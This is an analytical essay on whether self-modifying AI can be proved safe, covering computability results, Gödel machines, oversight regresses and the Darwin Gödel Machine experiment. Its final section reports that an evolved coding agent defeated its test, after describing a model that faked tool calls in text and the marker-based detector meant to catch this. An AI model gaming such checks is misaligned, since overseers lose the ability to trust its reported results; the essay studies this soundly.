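Legg's theorem does not rule out proving the conditional, because the proof need not establish that e is powerful. For the wrapped program W, T proves something stronger, that W is safe whether or not it is powerful. The conditional is useful where safety depends on ability, as with a car that avoids collisions only if it predicts the traffic correctly. Membership in P_n is too weak a premise for such a car, because a member of P_n may make any finite number of mistakes before its guesses become reliable, and one mistake in traffic can be fatal. If the premise is false, the conditional gives no protection. The assurance is therefore no stronger than the evidence for the system's abilities, which has to come from trials or some other source.

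The commenter's example of such research is work on agents with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given computation halts. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, researchers proved that such an agent cooperates if it can read its opponent's program and finds it equivalent to its own. Artir, who wrote the post, replied that he saw a big gap between results about simple agents in simple games and a proof that a full artificial general intelligence is friendly.

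### Prediction with a limit on computing time

Hibbard also replies to Legg's theorem about predictors by pointing out that the difficulty comes entirely from sequences that take very many steps to compute. For any computable increasing function f, let C_f be the set of sequences for which some program computes the nth bit in fewer than f(n) steps for all sufficiently large n. A single predictor learns every sequence in C_f. Legg had already proved this for f(n) = 2^n.

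After reading n bits, Legg's predictor for 2^n runs every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. It keeps the programs that have output at least n + 1 bits, the first n of which match the bits it has read. It then predicts the next bit output by the first of these programs in a fixed order, or 1 if there are none. Suppose that a program g generates the sequence fast enough. Once n is large, the predictor always keeps g, so only a program earlier in the order can cause a mistake. Each earlier program causes at most one, because its output no longer matches the sequence afterwards. There are finitely many earlier programs, so the predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

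Peano arithmetic can carry out this proof, and the predictor's text is short, so a limit on computing time removes the obstacle to proof. Hibbard argues that, for n above 400, the predictor can still learn any sequence that our universe can generate. He cites Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10^120 elementary operations in its history, which is less than 2^n for such n.

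He adds that the predictor needs too much computing time to run in our universe. After 200 bits it would have to run about 2^201 programs for up to 2^201 steps each, more than 10^120 steps in total. The guarantee is also weak, because with g of length 400 the argument allows up to about 2^401 mistakes, more than the number of bits the universe could have produced. Hibbard leaves open whether an efficient predictor exists.

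Legg had considered limiting the running time of the programs to be predicted and found that this makes the problem trivial unless the predictor's resources are limited too. He expected that limiting both would make the analysis much harder. Hibbard obtained similar results for games between a predictor and an evader, a program that sees the predictions and tries to falsify them. For each time bound f, he constructs an evader that learns to evade every predictor running within f, and a predictor that learns to predict every evader running within f. The side with enough computing power to simulate all possible opponents wins. The provable predictor succeeds because it has far more time than the programs it predicts.

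### Accurate systems, trust and human reasoning

A capability requirement can also refer to what people can do. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, considered systems that either answer a question or abstain by outputting "don't know". They have since revised their terms, and the definitions below follow Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a version for the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing:

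- a system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct;
- a group of people trusts a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate;
- a system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

In 2025 they had used "safe" to mean accurate and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean human-level reasoning. "Safe" in that sense has little to do with harm, since a system that correctly explained how to make a poison would count as safe. Their theorem is that an accurate system that some group trusts cannot have human-level reasoning.

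The simplest case concerns a system A that judges whether programs are well-behaved, meaning that they halt on every input. Suppose A always finishes and makes no random choices. The proof uses a program that obtains its own text, by the device described earlier, and submits it to A:

```
program G:
    if A(G) = "well-behaved":
        loop forever
    otherwise:
        return 0
```

If A answered "well-behaved", G would loop forever and the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer, so G returns 0 and is well-behaved. "Not well-behaved" would also be false, so A must answer "don't know". But anyone who assumes that A is accurate can use this reasoning to conclude that G is well-behaved.

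To cover systems that may run forever or choose at random, Panigrahy and Sharan use a G that takes two inputs, a program P and a record t of a run of A on P. G checks the record step by step. If the record is valid and ends in "well-behaved", G runs P on the pair (P, t) and puts "Not" in front of the output. Otherwise, G returns 0. If A is accurate, every P that G runs halts, so G always halts. Now suppose that a valid record t of A's run on G ends in "well-behaved". On the input (G, t), G would have to output its own output with "Not" in front, which is impossible. This is the same argument as the one about d, with "Not" in place of "plus one" and a record of A's run in place of a proof that a program is total.

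Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other tasks. If A judges whether programs ever enter harmful states, there is a program that runs A on its own text and enters a harmful state only if A answers "harmless". They also cover systems that answer with probabilities. If A always finishes and its stated probabilities of halting are within 0.25 of the true ones, there is a program that estimates A's answer by running A many times and then tends to do the opposite. This program halts with probability at least 0.99, but A abstains every time.

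In a version with a time limit, people who trust A have a short proof that a certain program does not halt within s steps, but A must answer "don't know" if A runs for at most s − c steps, where c is a small constant. A system with somewhat more than s steps could run the program for s steps and report whether it halted. As with Hibbard's predictor, the obstacle disappears when the system has more time than the program it evaluates.

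The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that A is accurate, which people may make and A may not. Without it, people can prove only that if A is accurate, then G is well-behaved. That proof is short and elementary, and A could find it as well. To conclude that G is well-behaved, people add the assumption, which Panigrahy and Sharan allow them to base on experience, or even to be mistaken about. The "provably correct solution" is thus a proof from an assumption. A may be able to prove everything that people can prove without the assumption and still fail the definition.

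Suppose instead that T is sound and both sides work from its axioms alone. Let A search the proofs in T and call a program well-behaved or not well-behaved when it finds a proof of either. This A is accurate. Given unlimited time, it also solves every instance that people can solve by a proof in T, so it has human-level reasoning. People cannot prove in T that G is well-behaved, because A would find the same proof, and the argument above shows that an accurate A never gives that answer. For the same reason, they cannot prove in T that A is accurate. Anyone who can prove A's accuracy is using axioms that go beyond T, which explains why she can prove more than A can. A system can therefore be accurate and match people who reason in T, even though no proof in T shows that it is accurate.

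One could also try to give A the missing assumption. Panigrahy and Sharan consider an improved system A′ that solves G, but reply that the construction then yields a new program for A′. If A instead adopts the axiom that A itself, with this axiom included, is accurate, it can complete the proof and answer that G is well-behaved, but by the argument above it is then no longer accurate. A therefore cannot assume its own accuracy without error, although people can.

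The same asymmetry can work against humans. Suppose a program asks a mathematician whether it is well-behaved, loops forever if she answers yes, and stops otherwise. If she always replies and is never wrong, she can't answer yes or no, so she has to reply "don't know", and the program stops. A system that assumes she is accurate can prove that the program stops. By the standard that Panigrahy and Sharan apply to A, she would fall short of the system.

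## Whether general intelligence depends on self-reference

Few people would ask an AI system to compute d or to belong to P_n, so the critics need a reason why general intelligence itself would make a program impossible to prove safe. The reason they give, as the first premise of their argument, is that a generally intelligent agent must reason about itself, including about whether its reasoning is reliable.

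### Hofstadter and Penrose

The idea that self-reference is central to intelligence owes much to *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He compared the mind to Gödel's construction, in which formulas about numbers also describe formulas. He called such structures "strange loops", meaning roughly a series of levels in which moving upward eventually leads back to the start. The science writer John Horgan takes him to hold that any intelligent machines we ever build must have "loopy" minds.

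Much of Hofstadter's writing, however, is about having a self. According to Physics Today's review of his 2007 book *I Am a Strange Loop*, he broadly equates consciousness, thinking and the soul, and traces them all to a strange loop in the brain. Marcus's *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* reprints a letter in which Hofstadter grants that recursion is somewhat relevant to consciousness and the "I", though not in the sense his correspondents intend. These claims don't imply that an intelligent system must prove its own reasoning sound.

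In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that no computer program can match human understanding. In outline, suppose a mathematician is a program, and let T be the theory that proves exactly the arithmetical statements she can establish. She sees that T is sound, so she knows it is consistent. But T cannot prove ¬□⊥, the statement of its own consistency. She has therefore established a statement that T does not prove, which contradicts the definition of T.

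The doubtful step is the claim that she sees that T is sound. She may be sure of each theorem as she proves it and still be unable to establish that the whole collection is consistent, especially if T is a vast program that she would not recognise as a description of herself. Without that step, she knows only that if T is consistent, then ¬□⊥ is true and unprovable in T, and T can prove the same conditional.

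Neither outcome helps the critics much. If Penrose is right, and general intelligence includes human mathematical understanding, then no program is generally intelligent and there is no such program to verify. If he is wrong because the mathematician cannot establish her own soundness, then people are generally intelligent without being able to do this, which is evidence that general intelligence doesn't require it.

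### Generality as expressive power

Some critics say a system can have unbounded learning or provable properties, but not both. Gumbau Mezquita gives the most detailed recent version of this claim. He defines generality by what a system can express. Narrow AI, in his sense, works over structures with a decidable theory, such as the real numbers with addition and multiplication. A general system must express all computable functions, which requires the whole numbers, and any framework adequate for reasoning about it must contain Peano arithmetic.

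This definition of a general system is very easy to meet. A short interpreter for an ordinary programming language meets it, because it can run a program for any computable function, but nobody would call the interpreter intelligent. The requirement on the framework doesn't distinguish general systems from narrow ones either, since the proof for the tank controller already used induction over the whole numbers. A proof about a program can also use Peano arithmetic without the program itself reasoning in Peano arithmetic, just as a calculator adds numbers without storing any axioms.

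The more important part of his argument concerns change. He represents self-modification by a computable function Φ that takes the number of a program and returns the number of its next version:

x₀, x₁ = Φ(x₀), x₂ = Φ(x₁), …

Let P be the set of functions that count as safe, and let f_x again be the function that program x computes. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that Φ respects behaviour, meaning that if two programs compute the same function, their next versions do too. He also assumes that a program that never answers anything is unsafe and that its next version is unsafe as well. Finally, he assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. He then considers the programs whose status Φ leaves unchanged:

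K = {x : f_x ∈ P if and only if f_Φ(x) ∈ P}

Because Φ respects behaviour, whether x belongs to K depends only on the function that x computes. Rice's theorem therefore applies if K contains some programs and omits others. K contains the program that never answers, which is unsafe before and after the change, and omits the safe program that Φ makes unsafe. So no algorithm decides, for every x, whether x belongs to K.

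This theorem is correct. Gumbau Mezquita draws two conclusions from it. First, under these assumptions, no algorithm can take a program known to be safe and decide whether its next version will be safe. Second, only a system that eventually stops changing what it computes can have lasting certification, and he classes such a system as narrow.

The first conclusion fails for the example he uses to show that his assumptions are consistent. In that example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and Φ(x) answers at most input 0. The next version is therefore always unsafe, so anyone who knows that x is safe can reply "it won't stay safe" without computing anything. K is undecidable in this example only because the safety of x itself is undecidable.

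The first conclusion is true for some other choices of Φ. Suppose that on input n, the next version runs the old program on 0, 1, …, n, loops forever if any output is 0, and otherwise returns the last output. If the old program answers every input, the next version is safe exactly when the old program never outputs 0, and no algorithm can decide this for all such programs.

### A system that never stops changing

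The second conclusion is the one that matters for provable safety, and a small example refutes it. Call a program safe if it answers every input and never outputs a number above 100. Let Φ make the following change:

- on input 0, the new program outputs 0;
- on input n + 1, it outputs whatever the old program outputs on n, except that it outputs 200 in place of 7.

This Φ meets all of Gumbau Mezquita's assumptions. It respects behaviour. A program that never answers still fails to answer most inputs after the change, and the safe program that always outputs 7 becomes one that outputs 200. By his theorem, no algorithm can decide which programs keep their status.

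If the system starts with the program that outputs 1 on input 0 and 0 on every other input, then after t changes the current version outputs 1 on input t and 0 on every other input. No two versions compute the same function, so the system never stops changing, yet Peano arithmetic proves by induction that every version is safe.

The mistake is to infer from "no algorithm gives the right answer for every program" that "no certificate exists for this sequence of programs". CSER found the same quantifier error in the argument of Alfonseca and colleagues. For one sequence, the question whether all its versions are safe is decidable, because the answer is either yes or no, and one of two trivial algorithms, "print yes" and "print no", gives it correctly. What matters is whether T contains a proof that the answer is yes.

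The wrapper W described earlier avoids the possible objection that the example is too simple to count as general. Its proposing program M can change into any program, and W stays provably safe as long as the changes leave the checker, the default and the time limit alone. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply if a designer restricts Φ, but he describes the restriction as a small, fixed set of permitted changes that somewhat limits self-improvement. The wrapper permits infinitely many changes and protects only a small part of the program. How much this limits self-improvement depends on how useful it would have been to change that part.

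He also concedes that exhaustive search can decide a safety property of one fixed, finite structure, though in the worst case the search is hopelessly long. He concedes too that whether a particular deployed system ever goes wrong is an empirical question that no universal theorem can settle in advance.

These concessions imply more than he admits, because a self-modifying system is also a fixed program. Rutgers' *Lecture 6 Quotes*, a set of course readings, explains this with Lisp, a programming language in which a program can rewrite its own structure. At the level of Lisp, the program changes itself. One level down, the only program running is the Lisp interpreter, which stays the same while its data change. Likewise, the starting program x₀ and Φ together amount to a single program that runs the current version, applies Φ and continues. Exhaustive search may not be able to check this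 program, because the number of versions is unlimited, but a proof by induction can cover them all, as it did in the example.

Gumbau Mezquita considers certifying each new version of the system with its own proof, but argues that a chain of such certificates never amounts to a certificate of lasting safety. This is right if the certificates are obtained separately. T may prove "version t is safe" for each t without proving "every version is safe", just as it proves that the program for d halts on each n without proving that the program is total. But a proof that the first version is safe, together with a proof that every change preserves safety, does cover the whole sequence.

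### Finite machines, finite tests and supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita tries to rule out three other ways to avoid his conclusion. The first is the proposal by Melo and colleagues to build AI systems from parts that always halt. He grants that any one finite configuration can then be checked, but argues that a self-improving system needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might reach. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 shows that no algorithm can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in all finite structures. Particular sentences may still have proofs. For example, "if the elements are arranged in a line, one of them comes last" fails for the whole numbers but is true in every non-empty finite structure, and T proves this by induction on the number of elements.

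Gumbau Mezquita next argues against finite testing. Suppose that at stage t a verifier checks the program's behaviour on a finite set of inputs O(t) and approves the program if that behaviour is correct. He constructs a sequence of programs in which the one at stage t behaves well on O(t) and badly on all other inputs, so the verifier approves every program although all of them are unsafe. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, and the faulty tank controller illustrated the same weakness. He adds that any verifier that finishes must work this way, because it cannot inspect infinitely many inputs, but a verifier can also read the program's text and check a proof that covers every input, like the one for the tank controller.

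Lastly, he considers having one AI supervise another. He argues that a supervisor weaker than the system it audits can observe only part of that system's behaviour, so it can miss a violation in the rest. A supervisor strong enough to observe everything is a general system too, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on. In a finite chain of supervisors, the last one is always uncertified, and he maintains that in an infinite chain none is certified. He applies this to "scalable oversight", in which people or AI systems oversee more capable AI systems, for instance by judging a debate between them.

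The regress depends on two assumptions that a designer can reject. The first is that a useful supervisor must be able to represent everything the system might do. The checker in the wrapper only has to judge one proposed action at a time, and a short program that always finishes can do this, however complicated the reasoning behind the action. The second is that every supervisor modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor must be able to compute whatever the audited system can compute, but this doesn't imply that it must rewrite its own code. If its code never changes, there is no need to ask whether it will remain correct after its next change.

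The regress is a bigger problem when no simple checker can recognise a violation, as with a rule against misleading people. The supervisor then needs much of the system's ability, and someone has to establish that the supervisor judges well. But this difficulty comes from the specification and would remain even if the supervisor never reasoned about itself.

### Three meanings of self-reference

"Self-reference" can mean at least three different things in these arguments, and only one of them conflicts with the theorems of Gödel and Löb.

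A program may be able to obtain and process its own code. The blogger Changkun notes that every Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) allows quines, programs that print their own text. Hofstadter coined the name, and the general result is Kleene's recursion theorem. Self-modification requires only this access, since a program that can obtain its text can also write out an altered version.

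Giving a program access to its own text doesn't prevent a proof that it is safe. If the tank controller also printed its own code after each request, the level would still never exceed 100, for the same reason as before. The programs that defeat a supposedly universal checker do use their own text, but they defeat it by doing the opposite of whatever it predicts. Most programs with access to their own text don't do this.

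An agent may also have a **self-model**, which is information about itself that it uses in planning. A delivery robot needs data on its width and battery range, and a chess program may estimate how long it will take to search ten moves ahead. A self-model can be useful even if it is incomplete or slightly wrong.

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, describes an agent that consists of a reasoner, a predictor and an internal model containing partial descriptions of both. The agent tries to predict a chaotic system, in which small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is ε, the largest tolerable error is δ, and errors grow at least as fast as Cεe^(λt), then accurate prediction cannot last beyond

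(1/λ) · log(δ/(Cε)).

Suppose errors double every day, C is 1, the initial error is 0.001 and the tolerance is 1. Useful prediction ends after about ten days, and measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten more.

Ganguly's main claim is that no such agent can compute its own prediction horizon for every chaotic environment. He only sketches a proof, which appeals to the halting problem and Gödel's second theorem without deriving the claim from either. Even if the claim is true, the agent in the example can work out from the formula that its forecasts will be useless after ten days. The difficulty is in verifying its exact horizon in every environment, which takes much more than having a model of itself.

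The remaining possibility is self-certification, in which an agent proves that its own reasoning is sound. An agent that reasons in T would have to prove in T the reflection principle for each sentence S it relies on, which states that if T proves S, then S holds. The theorems of Gödel and Löb apply directly here, because T can prove this principle for S only if it already proves S.

Neither access to one's own text nor a self-model requires such a proof. Peano arithmetic can describe its own proofs and prove much about them without proving that all of them are sound. For example, it can prove, by checking every case, that none of its proofs with fewer than a thousand symbols ends in a contradiction.

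### Does intelligence require self-certification?

The first premise of the critics' argument is plausible if it means that an intelligent agent should have some idea of how reliable its reasoning is. A person who often makes mistakes in long calculations, for example, should check them. But people learn how reliable they are from experience, without proving that their reasoning is sound, and they can still predict much of their own future behaviour and plan around it. A program could do the same. No theorem of logic would prevent it from checking 1,000 of its earlier conclusions, finding three mistakes and estimating its error rate at 0.3 per cent.

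The third step requires the stronger reading of "reasoning about itself", on which the agent must prove its own soundness. The argument therefore seems plausible because of one sense of the phrase, while its conclusion that safety can't be proved depends on another.

Even an agent that acts only on proofs can do much of its work without self-certification. Once it has proved in T that an action is harmless, it can act on that theorem without the general principle that whatever T proves is true. It needs that principle to approve conclusions it has not yet reached. This happens when it considers building a successor that will also act on proofs in T, because it can't examine those proofs in advance. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* places the Gödelian difficulty in agents that must approve building agents very like themselves.

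An agent could improve itself without facing this difficulty if it adopted a new version because that version did better on a large set of trials, much as engineers now choose between versions of a program. This might be reckless, but the agent could still be intelligent. It needs a proof if its designers want to be certain that each rewrite is safe, or if its design requires one. The Gödel machine, for example, changes its own code only when it has proved that the change is worth making. So self-certification is better described as a possible requirement of provably safe self-improvement than as a requirement of general intelligence.

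### What language models add

In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) argues that recent AI systems have settled part of the question. In his judgment, they outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are well-defined enough to judge, yet nobody had to build self-reference into the neural networks, the computers they run on or the training process. He sets aside the instructions that tell a model about its role, since intelligent behaviour doesn't depend on them. He also doesn't count a language model's feeding each word it produces back into its input, which he regards as ordinary feedback.

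These models can nevertheless discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem. Aaronson attributes this to the same training that enabled them to discuss Pokémon and plate tectonics. He compares it with the history of computing. Engineers who wanted a universal machine only had to choose a sufficiently rich set of instructions, and the machine could then run programs on their own code without a component added for that purpose. He points out that the famous uses of self-reference in logic were proofs that something is impossible. He thinks the ideas about intelligence that turned out to be right were those connecting it with prediction and compression.

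Aaronson considers the reply that a strange loop might emerge in a language model during training, since nothing in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* required engineers to put one in. He doubts that anyone who had not grown up with the book would find this a useful way to think about language models. Alexis Hunt, commenting on his post, suggests that models may be able to examine their own reasoning, though it is hard to tell whether they are doing so or making it up. Hunt adds that models can review their work before submitting it and that other models help to train them, but agrees that nobody needs to build in a strange loop. Another commenter objects that Hofstadter was trying to explain consciousness, not intelligence, which fits Hofstadter's letter better than it fits Horgan's reading.

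Aaronson's evidence is about what engineers put into these systems, but a trained network may also contain structures that nobody designed. The evidence is therefore good evidence that engineers can build a capable system without a theory of self-reference, but weaker evidence that the system works without a self-model. It gives no support to the claim that intelligence requires self-certification, since language models became capable without any proof, inside or outside the system, that their reasoning is sound.

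If access to one's own text is a by-product of universality, it can't be what distinguishes intelligent systems from others, because a simple interpreter has it as fully as the most capable AI system does. But intelligent systems still have this ability, so a proof about one has to cover it. Someone verifying an interpreter can't assume that users will never give it its own code, or a program that searches for proofs about the interpreter. The interpreter described earlier, which discards every outward operation of the program it simulates, is provably safe on all these inputs because the proof doesn't depend on what the simulated program is about.

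## Machines that change themselves only when they have a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. It improves through proofs about its own code, whereas language models became capable without proving anything about themselves. If intelligence depends on self-certification in any design, it should in this one.

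### How the Gödel machine works

The machine's goal is a utility function. In Schmidhuber's standard example, this is the expected total reward from the present step t until the end of the machine's life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(end)]

The initial software has two parts that run side by side. A problem solver deals with the environment, using any ordinary learning method, while a proof searcher looks for rewrites. The searcher works in a theory T that contains arithmetic and probability theory, together with axioms describing

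- how each hardware instruction changes the memory;
- which events bring rewards, and what computations and actions cost;
- what the designers know about the environment, for instance that it follows one of a given set of probability distributions;
- the initial software, including the proof searcher itself;
- the utility function.

Describing the software inside the software involves no circularity, since a program can obtain its own text.

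The searcher runs many short programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of the available time. These programs can change a proof only through a few built-in instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying an inference rule to earlier lines, so they cannot add an invalid step. One instruction turns the current contents of part of the memory into a theorem with a time stamp, so proofs can use observations of the environment as premises.

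The searcher is looking for a program s, a time t₁ and a proof in T of the "target theorem":

u(switch to s at t₁) > u(do not switch at t₁)

The whole machine then works roughly like this:

```
repeat:
    run the problem solver for a while
    run the proof searcher for a while
    if it has proved the target theorem for some s and t1,
    and t1 is still far enough ahead:
        wait until t1, then hand control to s
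```

The new program s may overwrite all the old software, including the proof searcher.

"Do not switch", on the right-hand side of the target theorem, means that the present software keeps running and may find a better rewrite later. Suppose the machine has 100 days left and earns 1 unit of reward a day. It finds a rewrite that earns 2 units a day but deletes the proof searcher, so switching now yields 200 units. If further searching would find a rewrite after 20 days that earns 3 units a day, not switching yields 20 + 80 × 3 = 260 units, and the target theorem is false. If finding the better rewrite would take 60 days, not switching yields only 60 + 40 × 3 = 180 units. The target theorem is then true, and the machine switches if it finds a proof in time.

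### What the optimality theorem assumes

Schmidhuber's main theorem is that, if T is consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that switching has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof is short because the target theorem already includes this comparison. The result does not imply that s is the best possible program. In the example with the 60-day wait, the machine rightly gives up a better program because finding it would take too long.

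The theorem sometimes needs T to be sound, at least for target theorems, and not just consistent. Consistency is enough if the axioms describe the hardware and the environment correctly and completely and the machine's life is finite. T can then derive what would happen with and without the rewrite, so a consistent T cannot prove the wrong answer. But designers usually know the environment only in part, and a consistent T with one false axiom about the world may prove that a disastrous rewrite is beneficial.

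The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever improve. The machine misses some helpful rewrites because their benefit is not provable in T, and others because the proofs are too long for its time and memory. Schmidhuber acknowledges that one can construct environments and utility functions for which no target theorem is provable, in which case the machine would keep its initial software for its entire lifetime.

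He replies that if a rewrite has no proof of usefulness, people could not do much with it either. But people often adopt a change because it worked in trials. His better answer is that the machine can use trials too. Their results enter its proofs as theorems, and T contains probability theory, so the machine may prove that a rewrite has higher expected utility given those results. It may also prove that an experiment is worth running. It still cannot act on evidence if its axioms don't let it derive an inequality between expected utilities from that evidence.

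Finding the proofs is a much bigger problem in practice. If a proof-writing program has prior probability P and needs f steps, the searcher may take about f/P steps to get a proof from it. For a program of 100 random bits, 1/P is 2^100, or about 10^30. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in the sense that 1/P does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) considers such methods infeasible in practice and contrasts them with a system that engineers and tests its own replacement.

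The target theorem is about utility, so it guarantees safety only as far as the utility function includes safety. The machine can replace its goal only if the replacement scores better by the old goal, which gives some protection against goal drift. But if the rewards omit some harm, the machine may correctly prove that a harmful rewrite increases utility. For provable safety, a designer would have to make the machine prove Safe(s) as well.

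Like other agents that act only on proofs, this machine can run without proving its own reasoning sound. It needs the reflection principle only when the value of s depends on rewrites that s will make after finding proofs. It then faces the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty of approving those rewrites before seeing the proofs. Schmidhuber maintains that a proof of the target theorem automatically covers all later self-changes. The theorem's meaning does include those changes, but that does not show that T can prove the theorem in such cases. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* calls his criterion for switching "underspecified".

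### Why anyone wanted proof

Schmidhuber wanted proofs so that the rewrites would be optimal. Yudkowsky's reason, mentioned at the start, was that independent risks add up over many rewrites, and he had a billion of them in mind. If n rewrites each carry an independent probability p of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

With a billion rewrites and a risk of one in a billion each, np is 1, as in the earlier example with a thousand rewrites, and the chance is again about 63 per cent. To keep the total below 1 per cent, the risk per rewrite must be about one in 100 billion. Testing cannot realistically establish a rate that low. If a program passes N independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/N, so each new version would need some 300 billion trials under realistic conditions.

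Proofs in one theory share a risk of error because they depend on the same axioms. If the axioms are true, every theorem is true. If there is a 1 per cent chance that some axiom is false, the chance that a false axiom leads to a bad rewrite is at most 1 per cent, whether the machine makes ten rewrites or a billion. Each rewrite also carries a separate risk, since a hardware fault may corrupt the check of its proof. Schmidhuber grants that theorems proved on fallible hardware hold only with some probability.

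In his post, Yudkowsky limits the argument to rewrites that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to the code that represents or interprets the system's goals. He also presents proof as suitable for some stages of development, and concedes that the formal model is very far from how a realistic AI would work.

In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Fong objected to the idea of a billion upgrades with "deterministic guarantees of correctness". She argued that, by the halting theorem, an intelligent system cannot know how it would react to everything. But the halting theorem, like Rice's theorem, does not rule out a proof about a particular upgrade.

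### Does the risk have to accumulate?

A machine-learning researcher in the discussion with Yudkowsky doubted that a proof of safety was needed or feasible. He pointed out that almost any learning is self-modification, so existing algorithms modify themselves all the time without proving anything first. He did not claim to be sure, and thought it reasonable for others to pursue the logical approach.

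Part of the dispute was about arithmetic. Another participant observed that the risks need not be equal. If they are 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on, the total stays below 2 per cent however long the series continues. In general, a system has a positive probability of surviving indefinitely if no single step is certain to be fatal and the risks add up to a finite total.

*Indefinite survival through backup copies* analyses a case in which this happens. Suppose each copy of an object has a probability μ of being lost in any step, independently of the others. The chance of losing all N copies in a step is then μ^N. N only has to grow logarithmically with time for these chances to have a finite sum. If μ is 0.1, for example, log₂ t copies at step t are enough, which is about ten copies at step 1,000 and twenty at step 1,000,000.

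This helps a self-modifying system if an intact older version can take over when a new one fails, but not if the failure is irreversible or every copy has the same fault. Anyone who relies on the risks falling also has to explain why they would fall, for instance because the system gets better at checking its own changes.

The researcher's own proposal used a submartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never below its present value. Let X measure the state of the system on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is permanent catastrophe. If every rewrite meets the submartingale condition, the expected value of X at any later time is at least its value now. Since X cannot exceed 1, the probability that X is above 0 is at least the expected value of X. A system that starts at 0.99 therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe over any number of rewrites.

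A participant replied that this mostly restates the problem, and a simple calculation supports his point. If X is 0.99, the system can take a 1 per cent risk only if every other outcome raises X to 1, and after that it can take no further risk. The researcher answered that the restatement suggests a usable rule, which is to accept a risk only when it brings information that reduces later risks enough to compensate. Yudkowsky asked where the initial statistical guarantees would come from, because test results stop applying when circumstances change.

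Ordinary statistics can in fact give a guarantee that covers any number of rewrites. Suppose that candidate number t is accepted only if it makes no error in a fresh set of trials, and that there are enough trials to give any candidate with an error rate above one in 1,000 at most a probability of

0.05 / (t(t+1))

of passing. Over all t, these probabilities add up to 0.05. So there is at least a 95 per cent chance that no candidate with so high an error rate is ever accepted. The first candidate needs about 3,700 trials and the billionth about 44,400, so the cost of testing grows slowly.

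But an accepted version may still fail once in every 1,000 uses. That may be tolerable when a failure only means that a program doesn't compile, but not when a single failure would be catastrophic. Lowering the permitted rate to one in 100 billion multiplies the number of trials needed by 100 million, so Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for rewrites that could fail this badly.

Even there, the calculation shows only that failures must be very rare or share a common cause. It does not follow that the agent must prove its own reasoning sound. Proof is one way to meet that condition, and the agent need not supply the proof itself. With the wrapper described earlier, for example, a single proof covers any number of rewrites.

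### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the idea of a program that rewrites itself but drops the proofs. The paper argues that, without restrictive assumptions, it is impossible in practice to prove whether a change to an AI system will help. For example, giving a coding agent a new tool might seem useful but confuse the language model that operates it.

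They started with one simple agent, a language model that could run commands and edit files, and kept an archive of all working descendants. Each of the 80 rounds had four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent examines records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it gets a larger set.
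4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even with a lower score than its parent.

The tasks came from two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of problems in existing Python software, and Polyglot of exercises in several programming languages. This table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

| Test | First agent | Best descendant |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, subset | 20.0 | 50.0 |
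| Polyglot, 50 tasks | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 200 tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 200 tasks, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0 | 33.0 |

In the last two rows, Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model in the agent evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the results show that the improvements were not specific to one model. Progress tapered off when the original agent made all the changes, and it was also worse without the archive. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents.

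One would expect a drop like the one from 38.0 to 30.7 on Polyglot after choosing the best of many noisy scores. The SWE-bench figures have also become harder to interpret. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, and that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, in *SWE-bench Verified*, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. These faults make the absolute scores unreliable, but they do not easily explain the improvement, since the first agent and its descendants used the same model on the same benchmark.

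The experiment counts against the first premise of the critics' argument, as far as that premise rests on self-improvement. The agents read and rewrote their own code and became better at programming without ever having to show that their reasoning was sound. The evidence is limited because the language model did not change, the agents could not alter the procedure that selected parents, and all the tasks were in programming. A critic could still maintain that some more general kind of self-improvement needs self-certification, but would have to give a reason for thinking so.

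### What tests leave open

Zhang and colleagues report no harmful behaviour by the agents, but in a separate experiment one of them defeated its test. The language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as text without running the tool, and the researchers wanted the system to eliminate this fault. Their detector relied on special markers that the agent's code added to the record whenever it ran a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

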